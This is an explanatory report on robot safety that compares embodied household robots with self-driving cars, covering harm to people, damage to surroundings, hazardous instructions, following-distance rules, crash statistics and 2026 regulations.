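# Safety requirements for embodied robots compared with self-driving cars: harm to people, damage to surroundings and dangerous instructions

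## Three kinds of robot safety

An embodied robot senses its surroundings, uses learned models to decide what to do, and acts physically on the world. It need not look like a person, as Zheng Nanning, a roboticist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, stresses in *具身智能，在物理世界中成长* (2026), an explainer in the *People's Daily* (人民日报). Zheng defines it by a closed loop in which the machine senses, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. Self-driving cars fit that definition, and Zheng counts them among the forms closest to use at scale. Because this report compares the two, "robot" here means a machine that handles things or moves among people and takes instructions from them, and "car" means a self-driving car.

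Three things could go wrong with a two-armed robot that helps in a household kitchen. While reaching for a shelf, it could hit the person beside it in the face with its elbow. It could crack the glass top of the gas hob by letting go of an iron pan a few centimetres too high. It could also do exactly what someone asks and lay a cloth over a lit burner.

The blow to the face is a failure of body safety, which means preventing the robot's motion, contact, weight or fall from injuring people. The cracked hob is a failure of environmental safety, which means preventing damage to objects, buildings, animals and anything else in the surroundings that deserves protection. The burning cloth is a failure of semantic safety, which means recognising from meaning and context that an instruction or action is dangerous, and not carrying it out.

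Body and environmental safety are defined by what gets hurt, while semantic safety is defined by what the robot failed to recognise, so one accident can fall into more than one category. A fire that starts with the cloth, for example, can burn both the cook and the kitchen. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether better motor control would have prevented the harm. A better-controlled arm would have missed the face and put the pan down softly, but it would still have started the fire. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tests for this kind of failure. 央视新闻's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026), a Chinese state television report, describes two robots that were both told to lay a lamp's power cord across a lit candle. One stayed still, while the other carried out the motion flawlessly and scored zero.

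### The same words in other senses

Writers on robot safety divide the field in several ways and use the same words with different meanings. The most confusing is "body", which in Chinese robotics often means the robot's own hardware. *具身智能安全* (陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025), a report on a China Computer Federation meeting, summarises a talk that split a robot into a "brain" for planning, a "cerebellum" for motion control and a "body" of physical parts. In that vocabulary, the safety of the body would concern faulty or hijacked sensors and motors. In this section, "body" means the human body.

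The meaning of "environmental safety" also varies. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term for a robot's ability to notice dangerous conditions around it and reduce the risk, for example by turning off a forgotten burner. Here the term covers only damage that the robot itself does.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini Robotics models, sorts its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because no slice is a perfect barrier but a stack stops more than any one alone. This scheme classifies defences, whereas the kitchen example classifies harms. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous instructions, classifies harms solely by who or what is harmed. It treats an instruction as unsafe if the resulting plan contains an action whose estimated harm to a person, something else in the surroundings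 or the robot itself exceeds the threshold set for that entity. The harm from the cloth on the burner would therefore be classified by whatever burned.

The term "semantic safety" is used more consistently. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) uses it to mean interpreting a task's intent and context, including which regions the robot must not touch, and distinguishes it from guarantees about force and impulse. This report uses the term in a similar sense.

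Engineers traditionally use "safety" for random faults and unintended interactions, and "security" for deliberate attacks. In their survey of the field, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, and that accidental and deliberate causes often have the same effect on a robot. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same error in perception.

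### Physical and semantic safety as a spectrum

Where the kitchen example has three categories, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, work with two. Their physical safety takes in collisions, dropped objects, falls and excessive force, so it covers the elbow and the pan together. It also has a compact mathematical form. Write *x*(*t*) for the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t*, and *F* for the set of states that count as unsafe. Physical safety then requires that

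*x*(*t*) ∉ *F* at every time *t*.

In the elbow example, *F* would contain every state in which the arm hits a face above some speed. Because the condition is general and short, control engineers have had decades to build methods around it. Sinha and colleagues say these methods provide strong assurances for cars, drones, four-legged robots and spacecraft.

Semantic safety is harder to formalize. Examples of semantic hazards include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Recognizing these dangers requires more than positions and speeds. One also has to know that people eat blueberries and that heaters give off heat. Adding such facts to *F* runs into two problems. It is very hard to define a state space that holds both the geometry of a scene and its meaning as they change over time, and nobody can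 list all the constraints. Many of them go unspoken. For example, a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but would never think to say so.

After distinguishing physical from semantic safety, Sinha and colleagues place them at two ends of a spectrum with two axes: how far the judgement depends on context, and how much time passes between the violation and the harm. The elbow is near the physical end on both axes because it hurts immediately, in almost any kitchen. The blanket on the heater is near the semantic end because the same blanket would be harmless on a sofa, and the fire may take a while to start. The cloth on the lit burner is somewhere between them because the judgement depends on one visible fact, and the cloth can catch fire within seconds.

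A controller that predicts the next half-second of motion can stop the robot's elbow before a collision, but it would not detect the fire risk from the blanket, because the robot will have put the blanket down and left the room long before anything burns.

Environmental safety does not have a fixed place on this spectrum. A pan that lands too hard looks like a plain physical failure. But a robot that must not crack the hob may have to crack an egg a minute later, and only context distinguishes damage from cooking. Sinha and colleagues put one such case, a robot that crushes the contents of a bag of chips while picking it up, under a different heading, "misalignment", which covers behaviour that violates people's values or preferences even when the user means well. The axes are qualitative, so they help sort cases but do not measure anything. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question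 whether one set of methods can cover the whole range or each end needs its own.

### From a spoken instruction to a motion

Current robots that take instructions mostly rely on two kinds of learned model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. The VLM in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), for instance, accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motions directly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use both kinds, with a reasoning model drawing up the plan and a VLA turning it into low-level commands.

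In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". In the two-model design, the words and the camera video go first to the VLM, which breaks the request into steps: walk to the table, pick up the can, walk to the shelves, put the can in the bin. The VLM cannot move anything by itself, so it calls tools by writing requests that other software executes. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare the VLA, or a navigation function, as one of these tools.

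The VLA then receives a single step and the current camera images, and it repeatedly outputs joint commands as the scene changes. These commands come from the robot's action space, the set of all commands the robot can give its motors at a given moment. That space is large because one hand that Gemini Robotics 2 controls has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and the arms and legs add more. Meanwhile, the VLM uses the video to assess whether the step is complete, then moves on to the next step or tries again.

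This last link is weaker than one might expect. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 places a video frame in the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time. It is much better at finding the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of about a second doesn't matter for many chores, but with a full cup of hot coffee it may scald someone.

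An error can enter anywhere along this chain, and where it enters affects who or what could catch it. The cloth on the burner is visible in the text of the plan before any motor turns. But "Take a plate from the shelf" is a harmless plan, and no check of its wording would reveal where the robot's elbow will pass. Feng and colleagues note that text-based guardrails do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the hardware and the surroundings, so an instruction with no harmful language can still end in a hazardous motion. A robot can also produce a sensible plan and then move in a way that contradicts it, which Sinha and colleagues describe as a mismatch between reasoning and action.

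### Hazard, risk and the engineer's vocabulary

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its terms from ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machine design. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface, a sharp edge or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to it, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. For example, a lit burner is a hazard for as long as it is on, and a hazardous situation arises when somebody's sleeve or the robot's cloth comes near it.

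Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and safety in this tradition means freedom from *unacceptable* risk, not from all risk. Safety is related to reliability but is not the same thing. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The danger depends on what those mistakes are, since dropping a pan of oil could put somebody in hospital, while dropping socks is only a nuisance. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, observes that an attack that only makes a robot stall or fail its task may not be a safety violation.

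Functional safety is protection against harm caused by faults in hardware or software. For example, if the sensor in a robot's elbow breaks, the controller may keep driving the arm forward because it has the wrong angle. Engineers guard against this with spare sensors, brakes, and circuits that they have assessed to a required level of reliability. A function assessed this way is called "safety-rated". Google DeepMind is still researching its learned models' ability to detect people entering the work area and stop, and describes it as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

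Now suppose that every part works, but in strong afternoon sun the camera image barely shows a low blue flame, and the VLM wrongly identifies the burner as off. Safety of the intended functionality is protection against this kind of harm, which occurs when a system's sensing or judgement falls short although nothing has broken. Homes often present AI models with unfamiliar scenarios and conditions at the edge of what they can handle, and Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that the danger is greatest in these cases.

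Three more terms describe the limits within which a maker can call a machine safe. The operational design domain, a term from driving automation, is the set of stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather; for the kitchen robot, perhaps a level floor, good light and no small children in the room. A safe state is a condition that the machine can enter when it fails and in which it poses no unacceptable risk. An arm on a fixed pedestal can usually stop and lock its brakes, but a robot balancing on two legs may fall if it does the same. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

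### From fences to open instructions

For most of the history of industrial robots, the main protection for people was distance. *ANNIE* recounts that factories generally kept people out of the workspace of these fast, powerful machines. Feng and colleagues call this the functional-safety stage. It focused on component failure, and its standards include IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 10218 for industrial robots.

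Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so it is impractical to rely on distance alone to protect them. Safety then also depends on how much contact a human body can tolerate, and the specification ISO/TS 15066 tabulates limits for force, pressure and energy. Feng and colleagues call this stage physical safety. Behavioural safety, the most recent and least codified kind, covers hazards that come from the robot's own decisions in an open world that it observes only in part. These include the hazards of a robot that accepts any spoken instruction.

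Later stages did not replace earlier ones, and Feng and colleagues insist that a robot run by a large model still needs its mechanical interlocks and compliant joints. Body safety can therefore draw on a longer engineering tradition than semantic safety can. None of the three stages, as Feng and colleagues describe them, focuses mainly on preventing damage to the surroundings, the concern of environmental safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, found a similar emphasis in research, with most studies dealing with physical safety, mainly collisions, compliant mechanisms, hardware faults and falls.

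Most robots in service are also of the older kind. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them doing a single repetitive job. Humanoids are still few, but shipments are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 or so in 2026. Developers of autonomous vehicles used learned models in an open world before humanoid makers did. According to Feng and colleagues, autonomous vehicles set off the behavioural stage, and two of its main standards, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality and UL 4600 on safety cases, were developed with cars in mind.

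## How self-driving cars are made and shown to be safe

### A limited domain and a shared rulebook

The driverless taxis of 2026 drive without supervision, but only under certain conditions. This puts them at Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association. Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves under all conditions, do not exist yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

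These conditions make up the operational design domain, and keeping it small is the first safety measure. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin one at a time. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. They have little experience of snow because it rarely snows in the cities where they built up their record. Waymo says that a car that meets something confusing can also contact a human agent for more information.

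Inside the domain, traffic law specifies much of the behaviour that programmers would otherwise have to define. Lanes, signals and speed limits determine how the car should behave and make it possible to predict roughly what everybody else will do. But the law doesn't set numerical limits for everything. It also imposes a duty of care, which obliges people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt others, and the courts decide what that means.

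Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, tried to express this duty mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another. The aim is that the car never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It can still be involved in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars on every side and can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it.

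### A rule for following distance

The first of the five rules becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. Suppose that the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too, but only gently. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. With single letters for the quantities, the smallest safe gap is

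*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here

- *d* is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car;
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the gentlest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards;
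- *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car must keep.

Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes, at 8 m/s² at most. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² at least. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 m before braking and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, which takes a little over two seconds to cover at 20 m/s.

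Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most *a* until the response time is over, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous episode ends without a collision, so the next one starts from a safe gap. When there are several other cars, the rear car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest, which takes little computation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion.

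The proof depends on assumptions about how other people drive. In the simple case, the front car must not reverse or brake harder than *B*. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap grows from 43 m to 48 m, and a rear car that kept the shorter gap may hit it. A car that assumes every vehicle ahead can stop instantly needs a gap of 68 m, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, since choosing *B* means deciding what one driver may reasonably expect of another. A front driver who brakes harder than *B* is to blame for a resulting crash, but the rear car may still be unable to avoid it.

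### Broken parts and bad judgement

The distance rule is only useful if the brakes work and the car has detected the vehicle in front. ISO 26262, one of two standards that deal with these conditions, covers functional safety in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. At level D, random hardware faults should breach a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, which raises its hazard ratings.

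A car can meet all of these requirements and still crash because its software made a bad decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no standard covered safe decision-making. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, was published in full in 2022 and partly covers it. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker has to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones.

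Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous about once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same danger only about once in a billion hours. Checking the sensors would then take something like 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. The argument depends mostly on independence, which is the assumption I would expect to fail first in fog or low sun, since both can degrade several sensors at once.

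### Stopping as a fallback

When a Level 4 car can no longer drive safely, it has no driver to hand over to, so it must bring itself to a safe state. Usually that means pulling over, or stopping in its lane if it can't get any further. This works because a car on four wheels stays where it is once it has stopped.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car did so with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its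 cars so that they would stay stopped after a crash of this kind.

The first impact fits the RSS model, since another driver had created a situation that no sensible following distance could have prevented, but the dragging does not. No part had failed, and the steering and motors followed the software's commands. The car left a safe stop to begin a manoeuvre that would have been safe after a different crash. Choosing between the two required correct information about what had just happened and where the woman was.

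Staying still can also do harm, because a car stopped in a live lane may get hit from behind or block an ambulance. Waymo includes crashes into its stopped cars in its statistics, but a count of crashes would not include a delayed ambulance. The dragging would not have raised the count either, because it worsened the woman's injuries in a crash that would already be counted.

### Scenario tests

Makers look for such failures before release by testing the software in chosen situations in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% figure is more informative because replacing the driver who started the crash, for example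 by running a red light, is an easier test.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have two objections to this kind of evidence. Developers may fit the software to the test, so that it passes the listed scenarios but fails similar ones. And a simulator that correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy may be wrong about the next. Suppose a new version very occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. The old version never did this, so nobody had a reason to model how people would react, and the simulator shows no crash. The researchers also object to using "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver takes over from the software, because a company can keep that number low by testing on quiet streets.

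### How many miles are enough

Driving on real roads avoids the problem with simulators, but serious crashes are rare, so it takes a very long time. Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without any failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with failure rate *p* would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

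(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* must be at least about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the requirement was 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would make the requirement 214 to 273 million miles.

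The requirement of 3/*p* miles assumes that no deaths occur, and a single death raises it to about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles at Kalra and Paddock's rate. Even then, the result would show only that the car is no worse than people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that society will demand a car a thousand times safer, which takes a thousand times the distance. They also say that changing one line of the planning software would restart the count. Restarting is strictly correct, but it seems too severe as a practical rule, because most changes leave most of the driving as it was.

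### Driverless crash rates in 2026

Waymo has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock required. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo still does not report a separate rate for deaths because the distance is too short for a statistically significant comparison in those cities. For more common outcomes, it compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The comparison gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and it counts every crash regardless of fault.

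| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated here from the crash counts. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier journal article by Waymo researchers and others, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark,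 with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

IIHS checked the claim independently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers could not calculate rates for Cruise or other companies because only Waymo had supplied its mileage.

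The pattern of crashes also fits what we'd expect from a distance rule, because a car controls the gap in front of it much better than the one behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### Objections to the human baseline

IIHS found a much smaller advantage in some cities. In San Francisco the reduction was 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but Waymo's benchmark for human drivers probably contributes to the gap too. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes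 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 73%.

Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because it estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries do not include this correction.

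Human drivers also have older cars, and some are drunk or tired. The age of the cars makes little difference to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Drunk or tired driving is harder to adjust for, since nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

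Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than human data. The IIHS researchers would agree, since they call their own method of reading every report unsustainable as fleets grow. Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of crash types cannot give a crash rate.

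None of these objections comes close to cancelling the difference in injury crashes, but they do limit how widely the result applies. It holds for one company, on mapped city streets without snow, averaged over many versions of the software.

### Rules in force in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, test on tracks and real roads as well, and keep monitoring its cars after release. Each car must record safety-relevant data. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules rely on a safety case rather than a single pass mark.

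The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the first, from 1958, they become UN Regulation 185, and a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* by CTV News quotes January 2027 from an official of the responsible UN working party. The later date is consistent with the six months that the 1958 treaty gives members to object, so Regulation 185 is probably not yet in force in December 2026. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second treaty, which leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law. China has drafted a mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval in June, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026).

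UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways with a driver ready to take over. The European Union has had technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, and Germany has allowed driverless operation in approved areas since 2021. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, while states such as California decide which companies may test self-driving cars and carry passengers in them.

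The new UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The crash statistics compare Waymo with all drivers, including incompetent and drunk ones, so even a 95% reduction doesn't show whether a car meets that standard. A maker has to argue in its safety case that its car does, using scenario tests that compare the car with a model of an attentive driver.

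## Why robots pose a harder problem than cars

The new UN rules can require a car to match a competent human driver because driving is a single job, and people largely agree on what good driving is. Household robots have no comparable standard, because cooking, cleaning and caring for somebody are different jobs, and an owner may ask for all of them in one morning. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* (2025) says that "humanoids have a harder job than cars", because homes and construction sites vary far more than highways do. Of the several reasons for calling robots the harder problem, the number of ways a robot can move is the most eye-catching, but it is one of the weaker ones.

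### Counting the commands

At any moment, a car's software mainly chooses how far to turn the wheels and how hard to accelerate or brake. With ten levels for each, the action space contains 10² = 100 commands. A humanoid with thirty joints and ten levels for each has 10³⁰. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives the human hand about two dozen degrees of freedom and some robot hands as many as 27, so thirty is a modest figure that a good pair of hands alone would exceed.

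Much of the difference comes from the counting method. Dividing each control's range into twenty levels instead of ten multiplies the car's total by four and the humanoid's by about a billion, although neither machine has changed. Joints also move together, as when fingers close around a mug and bend more or less in step. A VLA that has learned from human demonstrations will never use most of the 10³⁰ combinations, which amount to twitching. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ryan Peterman in *Sergey Levine* (2026) that the company's model outputs one long list of numbers for every robot and fills the unused places with zeros. Levine had many research ideas for handling different robot bodies, but the company used none of them.

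For safety, the shape of the forbidden region *F* matters more than the number of commands. If *F* is every state in which some joint moves too fast, the software can check each joint separately, so it needs thirty comparisons rather than 10³⁰. Keeping the whole robot behind a line on the floor takes some geometry, but the work still grows only with the number of body parts. *F* is difficult to check when its boundary depends on many joints at once and on something outside the robot. For example, whether the elbow may rise another five degrees depends on the shoulder, the waist and the position of the cook's head, which keeps changing.

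Extra joints can make a robot safer. A car about to hit somebody can only brake or swerve, but an arm with seven joints can usually move its elbow out of the way while keeping its hand in place.

The count does matter for some kinds of proof. One way to prove that a machine can never enter *F* is to divide its possible states into a grid and check every cell. A simple model of a car needs four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), so ten divisions of each give 10⁴ cells. A robot with thirty joints needs an angle and a speed for each joint, which gives 10⁶⁰ cells, too many for any computer to check. Engineers then have to approximate or prove something weaker. A large action space therefore makes a robot harder to verify, but not in itself more dangerous.

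### Touching things on purpose

Apart from its tyres on the road, a car should touch almost nothing, so its safety rules can specify a distance to keep. If *F* contained every contact between a robot and its surroundings, the robot could never pick up a plate or help somebody out of a chair. A usable rule has to specify what the robot may touch, with which part of its body and how hard.

Even lifting a cup involves a limit on both sides. Two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup of mass *m*, each with force *N*. If *μ* is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup, friction can support at most 2*μN*. To lift the cup with upward acceleration *a*, the robot therefore needs

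2*μN* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Suppose that a flimsy plastic cup of water has a mass of 0.3 kg, that *μ* is 0.3 and that the cup buckles if either finger presses with more than 12 N. Lifting it very gently takes 4.9 N per finger, and lifting it briskly, at 5 m/s², takes 7.4 N. A grip of 8 N is enough for both. If the cup is wet and *μ* falls to 0.15, the requirements double to 9.8 N and 14.8 N. The same 8 N grip now drops the cup even in a gentle lift, and no grip at all will work for the brisk one because the cup buckles first.

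The distance rule for cars deals with uncertainty by assuming the worst, so a car whose brakes may be weak keeps a longer gap. A robot that doesn't know how slippery a cup is should grip it harder, but if it doesn't know how fragile the cup is, it should grip more softly. Cars sometimes face the same conflict, for example when hard braking risks a crash from behind, but a robot faces it whenever it picks something up. People solve it largely by touch. Newman reports that the human hand has about 17,000 tactile sensors, and that some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip but none has made them sturdy enough for heavy use.

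### The same action in a different state

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, treat the wet-cup problem as a general feature of machines that act on the physical world. In the notation of control theory,

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the present state, *a*ₜ the action and *s*ₜ₊₁ the state that results. The same action in two slightly different states can have very different results. A small change of pose moves the point of contact, for instance, and the robot may not know an object's mass, friction or stiffness. A maker therefore can't draw up a list of safe commands that ignores the state of the world.

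An engineer can check an action once, before the robot carries it out, against the worst plausible state, as the distance rule does. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that checking once beforehand is "fundamentally insufficient" is therefore a little too strong. But for many household tasks, this check would reject every available action, including briskly lifting a cup that might be wet.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a plan can match the user's intention perfectly and still be physically unsafe. Quickly grasping a fragile glass may take more acceleration than friction allows. Pushing an object to the edge of a table makes sense during cleaning, but is dangerous if the object could fall on someone. Tightening parts in a plausible order can still leave an assembled product weak. They trace the problem partly to training text, which uses verbs such as "push" and "lift" without describing contact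 points, friction or consequences. These examples show that such failures are possible, but the survey does not measure how common they are in working robots.

Both findings also apply to self-driving cars, which Ma and colleagues include among the systems they describe. Brakes that stop a car on dry asphalt will let it slide on ice. But a car faces the same few important unknowns on every trip, mostly the grip of the road and the movements of other people. A robot that handles objects often has to lift one to find out how heavy or slippery it is, and a minute later it picks up a different one.

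Robots also make lasting changes to their surroundings. Under the distance rule for cars, safe episodes add up to a safe journey. But according to Ma and colleagues, actions that are safe one by one can still combine into something unsafe. Levine gives an example, though he tells it as a story about childlike mistakes. A robot putting away kitchen utensils couldn't open the drawer, so it opened the oven next to the drawer and began putting them in there. The movement itself wasn't hazardous, but it would create a danger hours later if somebody preheated the oven with a plastic spatula inside.

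### Homes without a highway code

A robot in a kitchen has no equivalent of the lane markings, speed limits and right-of-way laws that govern driving, and what counts as correct behaviour differs between households. Objects can also become dangerous without looking any different. A pan that was safe to touch can be hot enough to burn someone ten minutes later.

A robot's tasks are also more open-ended. A driverless taxi carries people from place to place, while a household robot may have to cook, mend a tap and look after a grandparent. Newman points out how much context this takes, such as knowing whether a hitch in a nursing-home resident's step is normal or a sign of a coming stumble. A car doesn't need to know this because it should keep clear of a pedestrian in either case. A care robot has to decide whether to step in, and it could do harm by stepping in needlessly or by failing to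 step in when needed.

Earlier robot engineering offers limited help with this. The Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), a new nonprofit, observes in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) that decades of work on robot safety have dealt almost entirely with narrow systems in which "safety can be clearly defined", such as a factory robot that must not hit anyone who enters its workspace. Ma and colleagues likewise describe the industrial standards as written for structured workcells.

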